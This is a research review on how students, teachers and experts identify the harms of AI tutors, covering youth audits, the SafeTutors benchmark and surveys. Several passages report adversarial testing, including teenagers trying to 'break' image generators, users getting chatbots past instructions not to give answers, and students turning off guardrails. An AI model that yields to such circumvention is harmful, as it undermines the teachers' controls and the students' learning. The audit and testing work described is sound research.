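Vincoli and colleagues argue that designers of classroom AI usually consult teachers and leave school students out. They interviewed 16 secondary school students in Germany, aged 12 to 18, for 45 to 60 minutes each, using speed dating, a method in which participants react to several possible technologies in quick succession. The students were less involved than they would be in co-design, because they commented on the researchers' ideas and did not develop their own.

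The students saw eight storyboards about four kinds of decision: how much help to get, who sees their data, whom to work with, and which tasks to do. For each kind, one storyboard gave the student full control and another gave the AI full control. The researchers gave every storyboard both a good and a bad ending to avoid pushing the students' opinions in one direction.

The students wanted control over some decisions much more than others. They were generally willing to let a teacher or an AI choose their tasks, and one 12-year-old expected that many students, if they could choose, would pick the easy ones to get more free time. They disagreed about whether an AI or a person should help them. One liked the idea that AI is "for every student one teacher", while another preferred a person, who can see whether an explanation has worked. They thought AI would not understand friendships well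 enough to put people into groups.

Students felt most strongly about data. One described constant pressure not to make a mistake, and another worried that struggling with a single task would ruin the statistics. A student who knows that every attempt counts may avoid hard problems, the ones a tutor could help with most.

Yet students also saw why a teacher might want the data. One 18-year-old would feel more anxious about facing the teacher the next day, but thought the teacher could help more after learning that many students were stuck on a topic. These views are compatible if the teacher sees results for the class rather than for each student, as in the redesigned version of CoBi. The American team that worried about false accusations faced the same problem. Its tool gave teachers detailed reports on students' AI use, but the team later worried that students would feel "spied on".

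Some of the concerns came from the storyboards. One participant said students might feel unfairly treated if AI gave them different homework, but the bad ending of one storyboard showed exactly that. The concern about embarrassment came less from the storyboards, at least judging by the two on homework that the researchers reproduce. Four of the 16 students could not name an AI tool they had used, so they largely had to imagine what they were reacting to.

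Some American and Swiss students asked for hints instead of answers, but one 16-year-old predicted that students would "just click on all the hints" if nobody supervised them. The requests may be sincere and the prediction correct, since people can want a tutor that makes them think and still click through its hints the night before an exam. A developer who relied on the essays alone would build the hints and might not check how students use them.

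### From opinions to tests

In a user audit, people who use an AI system or are affected by it test it in a structured way. The educators in Hawai'i sketched tools for such audits. Unlike an interview, an audit lets a sceptic examine the same outputs or rerun the test.

Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning AI Auditing*, divide an audit into five steps:

1. Form a hypothesis about how the system behaves.
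2. Choose a systematic set of inputs that could show whether the hypothesis is true.
3. Run the tests and record the outputs.
4. Analyse the outputs, for example by labelling and counting them.
5. Report the results to people who can use them.

The second step is the main difference between an audit and a complaint. One AI-generated picture of a male engineer could be chance, but if a student asks for 50 pictures of engineers and 50 of nurses, the counts can show a pattern.

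### Seventeen teenagers try to break AI

Solyst, Peng and colleagues held two-hour workshops with 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025). Most were girls and most had some experience of computing, partly because the researchers recruited through after-school science and technology programmes. The teenagers tested an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions.

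The researchers asked the teenagers to "break" each system by getting it to produce something that was wrong, that they disagreed with, or that could harm people. The teenagers wrote down each input, the output and whether they thought they had succeeded. After a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI, they repeated the exercise for about half as long as the first time. They then used a prototype tool that shows the images from two prompts side by side, and wrote reports on any harm they found.

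Every teenager caused at least one failure. The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries in which a participant claimed success. They also agreed that 19 of the 20 reports described a harm, and found the reasoning convincing in 18. These figures suggest that the teenagers raised few false alarms, but they do not measure how many problems the teenagers missed. The people who checked the work had also taught the lesson.

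Several participants tested subjects they knew well. One who crocheted asked for pictures of crocheted clothes and saw that the stitches were not real ones. Another, an expert on sharks, noticed that an image showed the wrong species. Others tried slang and jokes from social media. One chose "brain rot" because only people her age use it. An adult tester would be unlikely to try these inputs and might not notice what was wrong with the results.

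The short lesson greatly changed what the teenagers looked for. Inputs about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% of the total before the lesson to 48% after it. Harmful bias rose from 35% of the problems they identified to 70%, while misinformation fell from 40% to 23%. Every report they wrote with the comparison tool was about identity, after they had seen examples that compared boys with girls and American men with African men.

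Solyst and colleagues see this shift as evidence that the teenagers had learned to think about AI's effects on society. It also means that the results partly reflect the lesson. The researchers warn that this kind of support could narrow what young people look for. An organiser who wants to know what teenagers would find by themselves should let them test before teaching them, and keep the results from before and after the lesson separate, as Solyst and colleagues did.

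### An audit with 1,200 tests

In the study by Morales-Navarro and colleagues, 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 went through all five steps. They were in an after-school programme at a science centre in the north-eastern United States. They tested the AI model behind Effect House, which people use to make filters for TikTok. The model changes an uploaded photo to match a written prompt.

The teenagers spent the first week making filters and auditing one another's. Most pairs ran only about 30 tests, too few for firm conclusions, so in the second week the whole group worked together.

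The participants began by playing with the model. One entered a photo of a Black woman with the prompt "tennis player" and got a white woman. With "basketball player", the same photo became a Black man. A researcher combined this and other ideas into the hypothesis that the model reinforces racial and gender stereotypes about jobs.

The participants chose the jobs from their own experience. One suggested nurses because his mother and her friends were all Black women who worked as nurses, but the group did not use that job. The final list of 25 included rapper and nail technician, which the researchers had not seen in any expert audit. The participants put each job into four prompts, such as "a happy carpenter", and tried each prompt on 12 photos the researchers supplied, for a total of 1,200 tests.

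The group ran all the tests with the same settings and saved the results in a shared table. The work was repetitive, and some participants stopped to try their own ideas.

Small groups chose which jobs to examine and how. Some judged whether a face looked older or more feminine. Others thought this was too subjective and counted wrinkles, grey hair or facial hair. Together, the groups analysed 13 of the 25 jobs.

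Most groups made TikTok videos about their findings, and one made slides. The groups aimed these at different audiences, including the model's developers, filter makers and other teenagers.

The researchers then labelled all 1,200 images themselves. Their conclusions were similar, although the numbers differed slightly in most cases.

| Result | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenters who looked like men | 91.7% | 94% |
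| Fast food workers who looked like women | 80% | 75% |
| Rappers with facial hair | 95% | 100% |
| Priests who looked like men | 100% | 83% |

The gap for priests is fairly large, but both counts support the same conclusion. The researchers at first agreed on only about half of the images when judging skin tone or exaggerated gender, so they replaced those labels with simpler ones.

The researchers relabelled the same images but did not rerun the tests. Their results therefore support the teenagers' counting, but do not show whether the model would produce the same pattern with other photos or on another day.

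The most useful finding was about age, which an audit limited to the original hypothesis would have left out. The researchers knew of no earlier audit of bias in images that had studied age, but five of the six groups of teenagers reported on it without being asked to. When the researchers checked, they found that the model had changed signs of age in 47% of the images. This was the most common change in the data, ahead of changes to gender or race.

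### How to audit a whole conversation

These audits tested image tools, search and filters, not AI tutors. In each test, a participant entered a single input and could judge the result almost immediately. A tutor's reply depends on everything the student has already written, and many of its failures appear only after several messages. Hazra and colleagues found that models which did fairly well in single exchanges failed much more often in longer conversations.

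Suppose some students suspect that a tutor gives away answers sooner when someone mentions a deadline. To test this, they could invent two students who are both trying to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and both start by guessing that x is 2, but only one of them mentions having a test the next day. They would hold many conversations as each invented student and count the messages before the tutor states that x is 5.

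A fixed script would soon fail, because the student's next line might not fit the tutor's second reply. The auditors would need rules for responding, such as answering any hint with "I still don't get it". They would also need to repeat each conversation, since a language model can answer the same message differently. In the TikTok audit, the group tried each combination of prompt and photo once.

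Students would be especially useful for writing the invented students' lines. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 chatbots made by 87 higher-education teachers and staff on an online course. The makers mostly tested ordinary use. For the chatbots that reached other users, their tests missed 74% of what the researchers classed as adversarial use. Those users were adults, but school students also know what they type when they want a chatbot to stop asking questions and give the answer.

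Testing with longer conversations would give the teenagers too much to read. If each of the 1,200 tests had been a conversation with ten replies, they would have had 12,000 replies to judge, and they got through only about half of the jobs as it was. A language model could play the students according to the teenagers' rules, and the teenagers could then read a sample of the conversations. But a simulated student may be more patient or articulate than a real one, so the teenagers should also check whether it sounds like someone they know.

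The auditors would then have to decide what to count. In the UK trial of LearnLM, teachers found few errors in the drafts they edited or replaced, but those interviewed said LearnLM kept asking questions for too long. Because no single question was the problem, an audit would need to record where the conversation should have ended as well as whether each message was acceptable.

Reading a conversation only as a whole also has drawbacks. Kobler and colleagues had language models rate whether students were exploring a subject or just looking for solutions. GPT-5's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 when it rated each exchange separately, but at only 0.47 when it rated the whole conversation at once. The study measured students' behaviour rather than the tutor's, but the result is a good reason to score each exchange first and then look for patterns across them.

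Auditors also need to know enough to recognise a failure. The teenager who crocheted could spot false stitches, but a student still learning algebra may not notice a false explanation of it. Students a year or two ahead could check the content, while those learning it now could judge whether the explanations are clear and when they would have given up.

Some conversations are unsuitable for young auditors. Surprise and disgust were the most common emotions in the reports that Solyst and colleagues collected, even though the participants were only comparing images. To test how a tutor responds to a student who gradually reveals abuse or thoughts of self-harm, someone has to play that student for many messages. Teenagers could advise on how a student might raise the subject, but trained adults should play the student.

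## What participation adds to expert assessment

Teachers and students can name harms and, in an audit, demonstrate them. How much this adds depends on what experts would have found on their own. Participants can easily improve on a general list of language-model risks, because it was not written with schools in mind. It is fairer to compare participants with experts who have studied AI tutors, such as Hazra and colleagues, who built the SafeTutors benchmark.

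### How SafeTutors is built and scored

Each of the 48 risks in SafeTutors is a way a tutor can work against something that learning researchers consider important. For example, people remember more when they have to recall things themselves, so one risk is that the tutor supplies what the student could have recalled. Another is "fluency illusion", in which a smooth explanation makes the student feel they understand and the tutor never checks whether they do.

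Hazra and colleagues took about 500 problems in each subject from existing datasets and had a language model write student lines meant to tempt the tutor into a particular kind of harm. In a chemistry example, the student asks how manufacturers make PVC, then wants only the steps, without explanation. The longer conversations have five to eight turns. In one about the price of socks, the student first asks for an explanation, later for the answer, and finally pleads with the tutor to do the problem. Another model filtered out unsuitable items, leaving 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 conversations.

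Six undergraduates checked a sample for scientific sense and realism. Three doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether examples fitted their categories, and 24 online workers did the same with simpler definitions. None of them was instructed to say whether a harm was missing from the list.

Three language models score a tutor by checking its replies against the definition of the risk, and the majority decides whether the harm is present. The harm rate is the share of replies or conversations that contain the harm. GPT-5-mini, the only commercial model in the test, gave false or misleading information in at most 12% of the single exchanges designed to provoke it. But it failed to let students judge or reflect on their own work in 66% to 73% of the exchanges about self-checking, depending on the subject.

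The rise in failures from 17.7% to 77.8% applies to only one of the 11 kinds of harm, an unhealthy relationship with the tutor, which includes excessive trust, dependence and emotional attachment. Across all 11, the average harm rate was 6 to 11 percentage points higher in long conversations than in single exchanges. The rate of false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

Long conversations also give a tutor more chances to fail, and the judges counted a conversation as harmful if the tutor failed at any point. If every reply independently had a 17.7% chance of failing, 62% of five-reply conversations and 79% of eight-reply conversations would include a failure. The tutors therefore may not have got worse as the conversations went on. The two tests also differed in their questions and in the judges' instructions. Testing whole conversations is still worthwhile because students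 who talk to a tutor for longer are likely to meet more failures.

### The two lists side by side

The table compares the risks in SafeTutors with the harms that 23 educators raised in interviews with Harvey and colleagues. "Both, in part" means the two lists contain related harms with different causes.

| Harm | Closest risks in SafeTutors | What educators raised | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less learning | Supplying full solutions, skipping reflection and many others | Students lose critical thinking and their own voice | Both |
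| False information | Invented facts, misleading scientific explanations | Hallucinations | Both |
| Biased content | Cultural or linguistic bias, one-sided claims | Eurocentric output, stereotypes | Both |
| Cheating | Doing assignments, hidden plagiarism | Students hand in AI's work | Both |
| Conflict with the curriculum | Definitions or notation that differ from the class's | Tools ignore the vocabulary and methods used in class | Both |
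| Stunted social development | Emotional attachment to the tutor | Students avoid group work and trust teachers less | Both, in part |
| Wider inequality | Replies that suit well-prepared students better | Poor districts cannot afford the tools | Both, in part |
| False sense of understanding | Fluency illusion | Nothing reported | Experts only |
| Rules applied too widely | Overgeneralisation | Nothing reported | Experts only |
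| Loss of privacy | None | Leaked data, abuse that no adult hears about | Educators only |
| Heavier workload | None | Hours spent finding and checking tools | Educators only |
| Lost teacher autonomy | None | Companies and districts decide without teachers | Educators only |

The experts' list is much more detailed about learning. A developer can test whether a tutor corrects a mistake before asking the student to explain it, but can't test directly for an educator's real worry that students are losing their critical thinking. However, the 48 risks overlap a good deal, so the experts didn't necessarily find five times as many harms as the educators. SafeTutors lists supplying a full solution, encouraging a shortcut and letting the student avoid thinking as three separate risks, but a tutor does all three when it tells a student "x = 5" too soon.

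The label "experts only" also applies only in relation to these 23 educators. One of the Swiss students who wrote essays about AI mentioned "false confidence", which is close to the fluency illusion.

SafeTutors omits workload and autonomy because its risks concern what a tutor tells a student, so having more experts read replies would not help. A benchmark could test for privacy risks, however, because a tutor might ask a child for personal details in a single message.

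### Estimating the number of missing harms

In the interviews by Harvey and colleagues, educators raised nine harms unprompted. Providers raised five, all of which educators also raised. One could try to estimate the total number of harms from these counts, the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. To estimate the total, they multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of marked fish in the second.

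Purely as an illustration, the same formula gives 5 × 9 / 5 = 9 for the interviews, which would mean that only nine harms exist and the educators found them all.

Harvey and colleagues list harms that nobody in their interviews mentioned, including the environmental impact of language models and their worse performance in languages with little training data.

The formula fails partly because the two lists are not independent. Educators and providers read much of the same news and work with the same schools, so both are likely to think of an obvious harm such as cheating. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

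The formula also assumes that people are about equally likely to notice every harm. Suppose there are 20 harms, 11 of which neither group can perceive. The interviews could still produce the same lists of nine and five, and the estimate would be nine.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers group the harms. If they had split privacy into leaked data and abuse that no adult hears about, the educators would have raised ten harms and the providers would still have raised five. The estimate would be 10 × 5 / 5 = 10. Whenever one list contains everything on the other, the formula gives the length of the longer list.

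### Risks that experts had already named

The main objection to the claim that participants find risks experts miss is that the interviews compare educators with providers, who build products and are not risk assessors. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares risks that developers describe when they publish a model, risks that researchers have listed, and harms recorded in a database of real incidents. Malicious use accounts for more than 22% of the recorded harms, 17% of the researchers' risks and only 4% of the developers'. Educators could therefore notice more risks than developers do, but no more than researchers.

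Experts had also written about three of the four harms that educators raised and providers did not: inequality, lost autonomy and stunted social development. The general lists that Harvey and colleagues started from include effects on jobs and unequal power. Their review of earlier work cites a 2022 survey by Wayne Holmes and colleagues, in which researchers on AI in education raised fairness and the agency of teachers and students. It also cites UNESCO guidance from 2023 that covers access and human connection.

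The extra work AI creates for teachers is the best candidate for a risk the experts missed. The same review mentions teachers' workload only as something AI might reduce, for example by planning lessons or helping students outside working hours. Yet 17 of the 23 educators brought up extra work that AI had given them.

Some expert knowledge also came from participants originally. Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Benefits*, reviewed 224 papers on the harms of generative AI in university computing courses. The harms they list include unfair accusations of cheating and licence fees that some institutions cannot afford, both of which school students and teachers have also raised. They credit the first demonstration of social harm to a study that quoted students who used ChatGPT to avoid the awkwardness of asking people for help. An expert who lists this harm today is partly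 repeating what those students said.

Research still gives too little attention to harms to relationships. Only 8.5% of the papers that Bernstein and colleagues reviewed mention social harms. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Generative AI Risks and Harms for Youth*, Chang and Razi (2026) also found that the 95 articles they reviewed documented harms to education and from misinformation well, but not cyberbullying or effects on mental health. Teachers and students could be especially useful in identifying these less-studied harms.

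Teachers and learners may also change which risks get priority. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers warn that a severe security failure may be easier to imagine than a severe but gradual change in society, which could affect the ratings. Such a ranking might place a slow loss of teachers' control over their lessons too low.

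The objection is therefore largely right about which harms appear on the lists. Apart from workload, the educators mostly added detail to risks that an expert had already named.

### Details that change a test

That detail can still make a large difference to what developers test. When SafeTutors' judges score a single reply, they treat it as a sign of harm if the tutor doesn't ask questions to find out what the student understands. The five teachers interviewed in Google's 2025 classroom trial had the opposite complaint, that the tutor kept asking questions after students had lost patience. None of the 48 risks quite describes this, although giving more help than a student needs comes close. Training a tutor to do well on SafeTutors might make the problem worse. The teachers' complaint suggests also testing whether the tutor stops asking questions once the student has understood.

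The pineapple problem from the workshops in Hawai'i is another example. SafeTutors includes cultural bias among its risks, defined as relying on cultural knowledge, contexts or language skills that the lesson does not require and that put some students at a disadvantage. A problem about pineapples would probably pass this test, since most students know pineapples. The educators suggested taro instead, but fewer students outside Hawai'i know that crop, so taro fits the definition of bias better. An assessor who had only the definition might keep the offensive pineapple problem and reject the better one about taro.

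Students can also bypass a tutor's guardrails. Bernstein and colleagues describe a study in which half of the students turned off a tool's guardrails to see full solutions, often because they were short of time. A benchmark that scores the tutor's replies with the guardrails on would not detect this.

Participants' comments also led Google to shorten its tutor's messages and the designers of CoBi to show teachers less.

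### Direct comparisons

In an ideal experiment, teachers, students and risk specialists would each spend the same time examining the same AI tutor and listing its risks. Researchers would then compare the lists with the harms that appeared once students used the tutor.

The closest equivalent in education is a study by Xiao and colleagues of chatbots made by higher-education staff. The staff's own tests covered 91% of the routine kinds of use but missed most of the adversarial uses that came later, such as fishing for answers or asking the chatbot to write an assignment. Giving away answers accounted for 38% of the failures in users' conversations, compared with 4% in the staff's tests.

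The makers usually knew that their chatbots might give away answers. In 92% of the cases where one did, its maker had instructed it not to. But the makers had rarely checked whether users could get round these instructions. They were educators, so experience in education was not enough to make them test for this.

The study supports watching users more than interviewing them, because users exposed these gaps through what they typed. It is also small, with only 23 combinations of a chatbot and an adversarial tactic, six of which the makers had tested.

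Outside education, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 960 American adults with an expert list of ways generative AI fails. Each participant read about one use of an invented chatbot, such as a teacher using it to comment on students' poems. About half then said what could go wrong, and the others read about a failure and described its possible consequences.

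Participants often mentioned errors in the chatbot's output but rarely mentioned problems that begin earlier, such as how companies collect data. They also raised four problems that were not on the expert list: over-reliance, unsatisfactory output, parroting and badly written prompts. Experts already know about over-reliance, which SafeTutors covers several times, so the participants found a gap in one list but not necessarily in what experts know. The participants were also unusually familiar with the technology, since 93% used at least one generative AI tool.

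Other research also suggests that users can find things experts overlook. Solyst and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary users noticed biases in image generators that expert auditors had missed. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) asked different groups of people to write scenarios about generative AI in the news. The scenarios contained new kinds of impact, which differed between groups.

Comparisons between experts and the public are fairly rare, as *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes. In some studies, both groups only rate risks that the researchers chose. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, American voters and AI experts rated the same 18 scenarios. Such ratings can show that the groups disagree about a risk, but not whether either group would have identified risks missing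 from the list.

The result of any comparison also depends on who takes part. According to *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (2025), students who rate their own AI skills highly mostly name risks to institutions and society, while less confident students worry more about themselves and their learning. Researchers who recruited only from an AI club might get a list much like the experts' general lists and wrongly conclude that students have little to add.

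### Privacy from adults

Experts, teachers and students each know something about privacy that the others may miss. Experts' general lists of risks include leaks, and two of the educators worried about abuse that no adult hears about. Students may like a chatbot because no adult is involved. One student quoted by Bernstein and colleagues found ChatGPT easier to ask because it seemed rude to keep asking a person for more detail. The 13-year-old in Germany who disliked a teacher coming over to help had a similar reason to prefer a machine.

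A chat that no adult reads can help a student with an embarrassing question, but it can also endanger a student who is being abused. Letting adults read every chat might protect the abused student but stop the other from asking.

One compromise is to keep chats private unless software detects signs of abuse, in which case it alerts a trained adult. The school would tell students about this in advance.

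Experts can measure how well the software detects mentions of abuse. Suppose students have 10,000 conversations in a year and mention abuse in ten of them. If the software catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will send about 109 alerts, only nine of them correct. Someone has to read all the flagged conversations, so students will lose their privacy in about 100 that don't mention abuse.

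Teachers can say who at the school has time to respond to alerts, and who should get the alert if a student accuses a member of staff. Students can say whether they would still ask an embarrassing question if it might set off an alert, and how they would word it to avoid that.

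## Why a reported concern is not a measure of risk

Interviews, essays and workshops produce long lists of worries, and a school or developer has to decide which to deal with first. How often people mention a harm, how worried they are about it, how likely it is and how serious it would be are four separate things, so counting mentions is not enough to set priorities. The table gives invented figures for two harms from the same AI tutor.

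| | The tutor makes a mistake in algebra | A student tells the tutor about abuse and no adult hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| People who mention it unprompted | 60 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Average worry when asked, from 1 to 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 1 in 50 conversations | 1 in 10,000 conversations |
| Seriousness | A few minutes of confusion | A child stays in danger |

The algebra mistakes rank first by number of mentions and the abuse ranks first by level of worry, but neither ranking measures risk, which depends on the last two rows. There would be 200 algebra mistakes for every case of abuse that no adult hears about, so someone still has to judge whether 200 brief confusions matter more than one child in danger.

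### Students who did not notice that they had learned less

People can report only the harms they notice. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that students with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but worse in an exam. They also tested whether the students noticed. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on it without books or computers. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice.

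| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | Comparison group | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had not learned less or done worse |
| GPT-4 tutor that gave hints, using solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers | 127% higher | No clear difference | They had done better in the exam |

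The percentages are relative to the comparison group's average. If that group had averaged 30 out of 100 in the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 25.

Interviews with both groups would probably have missed the chatbot group's lost learning and might have recorded a benefit for the tutor group that did not show up in the exam.

This seems to conflict with what students say elsewhere. Four in five of the Swiss students wrote that relying on AI reduces thinking. In *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools*, the teacher fitzyhistory (2026) argues that students know they are taking shortcuts and know what they lose by it. But a student can believe that AI weakens thinking in general and still not notice the effect after a particular lesson. An essay question brings out the general belief, but a student deciding whether to ask the chatbot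 for one more answer needs to notice the effect in that particular case.

In 2023, the ordinary chatbot solved only about half of the practice problems correctly. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so the effects could be larger or smaller today. Better answers would not necessarily remove the harm, because a student who copies a correct solution still misses the practice and has even less reason to suspect a problem.

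Trials published since then have found both gains and losses in learning. Undergraduates who used AI as a tutor in Contractor and Reyes's experiment still had an advantage a week later, whereas access to a tutor lowered grades at the University of Maryland. There is less evidence on whether students can tell if a tutor is helping or harming their learning. In Google's 2025 school trial, too few students answered the final survey to usefully compare their beliefs with their results. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, found that handing work to AI made people worse at judging their own accuracy, but they studied doing a task with AI, not learning from it. A closer test would have students predict their marks just before an exam, after a term with or without a current AI tutor.

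### Other harms that participants cannot see

Even students who feel strongly about data, as those in Germany did, can object only to uses they know about. A chat window looks the same whether the company deletes a student's messages after a month or keeps them to train its next model. The American adults who considered what could go wrong with an invented chatbot rarely mentioned data collection by companies. To find out what happens to students' messages, a school has to read the contract and check what the company stores.

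Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a tutor gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, and 23 teachers each read 100 conversations, there is a 79% chance that none of them will see the failure. Yet if a million students each have one conversation a week for a 40-week school year, the tutor will give dangerous advice about 4,000 times. Nor can we conclude from the teachers' silence that the rate is as low as one in 10,000, because at one in 770 there would still be a 5% chance that none of them had seen a case. Conversely, one widely reported case may lead many people to mention a failure that none of them has seen.

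People can miss slow effects because there is no single moment when something goes wrong. The Chinese summary of Brookings' premortem, *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), cites a study of 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries. The study found that the spread of 3G mobile internet between 2000 and 2018 weakened students' relationships and sense of belonging and lowered their scores in mathematics, reading and science. A student could hardly have noticed the effect on their own scores.

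Teachers and learners also struggle to tell from experience how deep a slow effect goes. Many people fear that cognitive offloading, or using a tool to reduce mental work, will erode the abilities they stop using. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) consider whether basic cognitive abilities might be more resilient. If they are, a student who always asks a tutor to factorise expressions could forget how to do it without becoming worse at reasoning in general. A teacher who sees only the weak algebra cannot tell whether the student's general reasoning has also declined.

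Finally, participants have no experience with capabilities that do not exist yet. No student has had the same AI tutor from first grade to graduation, with a memory of every mistake they made. People can imagine what might go wrong with such a tutor, as the teenagers did when they discussed classroom AI before ChatGPT existed, but they cannot report how often those problems occur.

### The same school, different worries

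Reported concern also depends on who answers. *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* found that students who felt skilled with AI had different concerns from those who felt less skilled. The answers came from 163 of the about 400 students at one upper secondary school in Finland. The school was taking part in a two-year project on AI in education, so its students had probably heard more about the subject than most.

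Students were given a list of 14 concerns and ticked any they associated with using AI for schoolwork. They also rated their own AI skills on four questions, giving a total score from 4 to 20. The most common concerns were that AI is inaccurate or biased, that using it involves cheating, and that students will learn less or become less critical and creative. Privacy was among the least common. Students who rated their skills lower ticked almost every concern more often.

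Skilled students may have less to fear, or confident students may overlook dangers. The results fit both explanations because the researchers did not test students' skills or measure how AI affected their learning. The less confident group were not beginners, either. The average self-rating was 16.8, and the researchers divided the students at 17, so a student who chose four out of five on every question, for a total of 16, was in the less confident group.

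A tick is also hard to interpret. The question asked which concerns "are related to" using AI in school assignments, so a student could tick the use of natural resources without worrying about it. The researchers report one item as cheating, but it said that teachers may consider the use of AI as cheating. Some students who ticked it may have feared a false accusation, like the American students who designed a tool to prevent false accusations, and not have worried that their classmates cheat.

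The finding about different kinds of concern comes from an analysis of which pairs of concerns students ticked and how these varied with self-rated skill, allowing for gender and year group. Students who rated their skill higher were more likely to tick pairs such as cheating and bias, while those who rated it lower were more likely to tick pairs such as less creativity and less critical thinking.

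Part of this difference could come from the calculation. The researchers gave less weight to each pair of concerns from students who ticked many boxes, so that those students wouldn't dominate the results. A student who ticked three concerns has three pairs, each with a weight of about 0.58, while a student who ticked six has 15 pairs, each weighted about 0.26. Students who felt skilled ticked fewer concerns, so each of their pairs tended to count for more. The differences were also small. One more point of self-rated skill raised the weight of the strongest pair, cheating and bias, by 0.022, and the researchers give no margin of error.

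Even if the pattern is real, it describes the students rather than the technology. A school could give the questionnaire to two classes that use the same tutor and get different lists of top concerns.

### What teachers put first

Researchers can also ask people directly what matters most. Yin, Karumbaiah and Acquaye (2025), in *Responsible AI in Education*, surveyed 98 school teachers recruited through the University of Wisconsin–Madison and local schools. The survey covered five principles: fairness, safety, transparency, students' autonomy, and performance (how effective the AI is). The researchers randomly assigned each teacher one of three invented tools. One marked students' work, one helped run the classroom, and one, the closest to an AI tutor, supported science learning.

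Teachers rated the importance of each principle, chose what they would do in a situation that involved it, and decided between principles that conflicted. Each answer scored between −2 and 2. For example, a teacher might call transparency very important (2), choose an action that went slightly against it (−1), and put it firmly ahead of safety (2). That teacher's score for transparency would be the average, 1.

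Fairness and safety had the highest median scores, at 1.5. Transparency had a median of 1, and autonomy and performance each had a median of 0.5. But teachers scored every principle higher when they rated its importance than when they chose an action.

The teachers' answers also depended on which tool they were considering. Scores for transparency were more than half a point lower for the science and classroom tools than for the marking tool. When transparency conflicted with safety, 42% of all the teachers chose transparency and 41% chose safety. But among those considering the classroom tool, 59% chose safety, while for the marking tool the most common choice was transparency, at 39%. Neither of these last two percentages corresponds to a whole number of teachers in the reported group sizes, so they may be slightly off.

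The ranking also reflects the conflicts that the researchers chose. They set performance against both fairness and autonomy, but they set fairness only against performance, so nobody had to choose between fairness and safety. Choosing one principle lowered the score of the other, so the teachers' strong preference for fairness over performance widened the gap between the two principles' scores.

In *Toward Teacher-Centered AI Design*, Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues compare the scores of what appear to be the same 98 teachers with their beliefs about teaching. Those who favoured rewards and measurable outcomes tended to give lower scores to fairness and safety, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.34. Those who saw teaching as a way to promote social justice tended to give higher scores to transparency and safety. None of these links remained statistically significant when the researchers analysed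 all the beliefs together with the type of tool and the teachers' classrooms. Of the teachers, 91 were white and 70 described themselves as liberal, so the results may not hold for American teachers in general.

Developers can learn from these surveys what teachers want a tool to protect, but not where the tool is likely to fail. A teacher may consider safety very important and also believe that a particular tool is safe.

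### When discussion raises concern

Talking about a harm can make people more concerned about it. In *What Constitutes AI Harms and/or Unfairness?*, Karumbaiah, Yin and Brighouse held workshops with 14 teachers in the United States and 15 in the Philippines, some of whom taught at universities. Before and after their workshop, the teachers rated on a four-point scale how far they agreed that AI tools can reinforce bias or unfair treatment, giving separate ratings for six parts of their work, such as assessment and lesson planning.

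In between, they discussed an AI system that gives feedback on students' essays. The researchers varied its effects. In one case, it helped one group of students and left the rest no worse off. In others, it helped one group at another's expense, or set students back at first but helped them later. In another, it very probably improved learning but carried a small risk of showing students racist, sexist or xenophobic content.

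Agreement rose during the workshop (p = 0.0039), with a large effect size of 0.62. The median answer stayed at 3 because many teachers did not change their answers. Those who did usually moved towards stronger agreement.

The technology did not become less fair during the workshop, so the increase in reported concern cannot reflect a change in risk. The teachers may have learned to recognise unfairness they had overlooked. After a long discussion of unfairness, they may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Without a comparison group that discussed something else, the results cannot show how much each contributed. Karumbaiah and colleagues plan to study the second possibility.

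The discussions help explain why people who agree about a probability can disagree about a risk. One teacher would still have used the tool despite a small risk of offensive content if the learning benefit was real. Another would not accept even a small chance of exposing students to racism. Both were responding to a scenario in which the risk was small, so they were disagreeing about how serious the harm would be.

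The same concern could also be more serious in one setting than in another. One teacher was comfortable with a tool that helped all students but some more than others, until the group considered college admissions. When students compete for places, a student whose work improves a little may still lose out to one whose work improves a lot.

### The Brookings premortem

In January 2026, a yearlong Brookings study, which Brookings called a premortem, concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently overshadow its benefits. According to slides by the Brookings researchers, the evidence came from more than 400 studies and 505 "participations" from 50 countries. It included interviews with at least 226 students, parents and educators, focus groups with 71 experts, and consultations with 232 other people. These groups add up to more than 505, so some of them probably overlap.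 The study also used a Delphi panel of 21 specialists, a method in which experts usually answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think.

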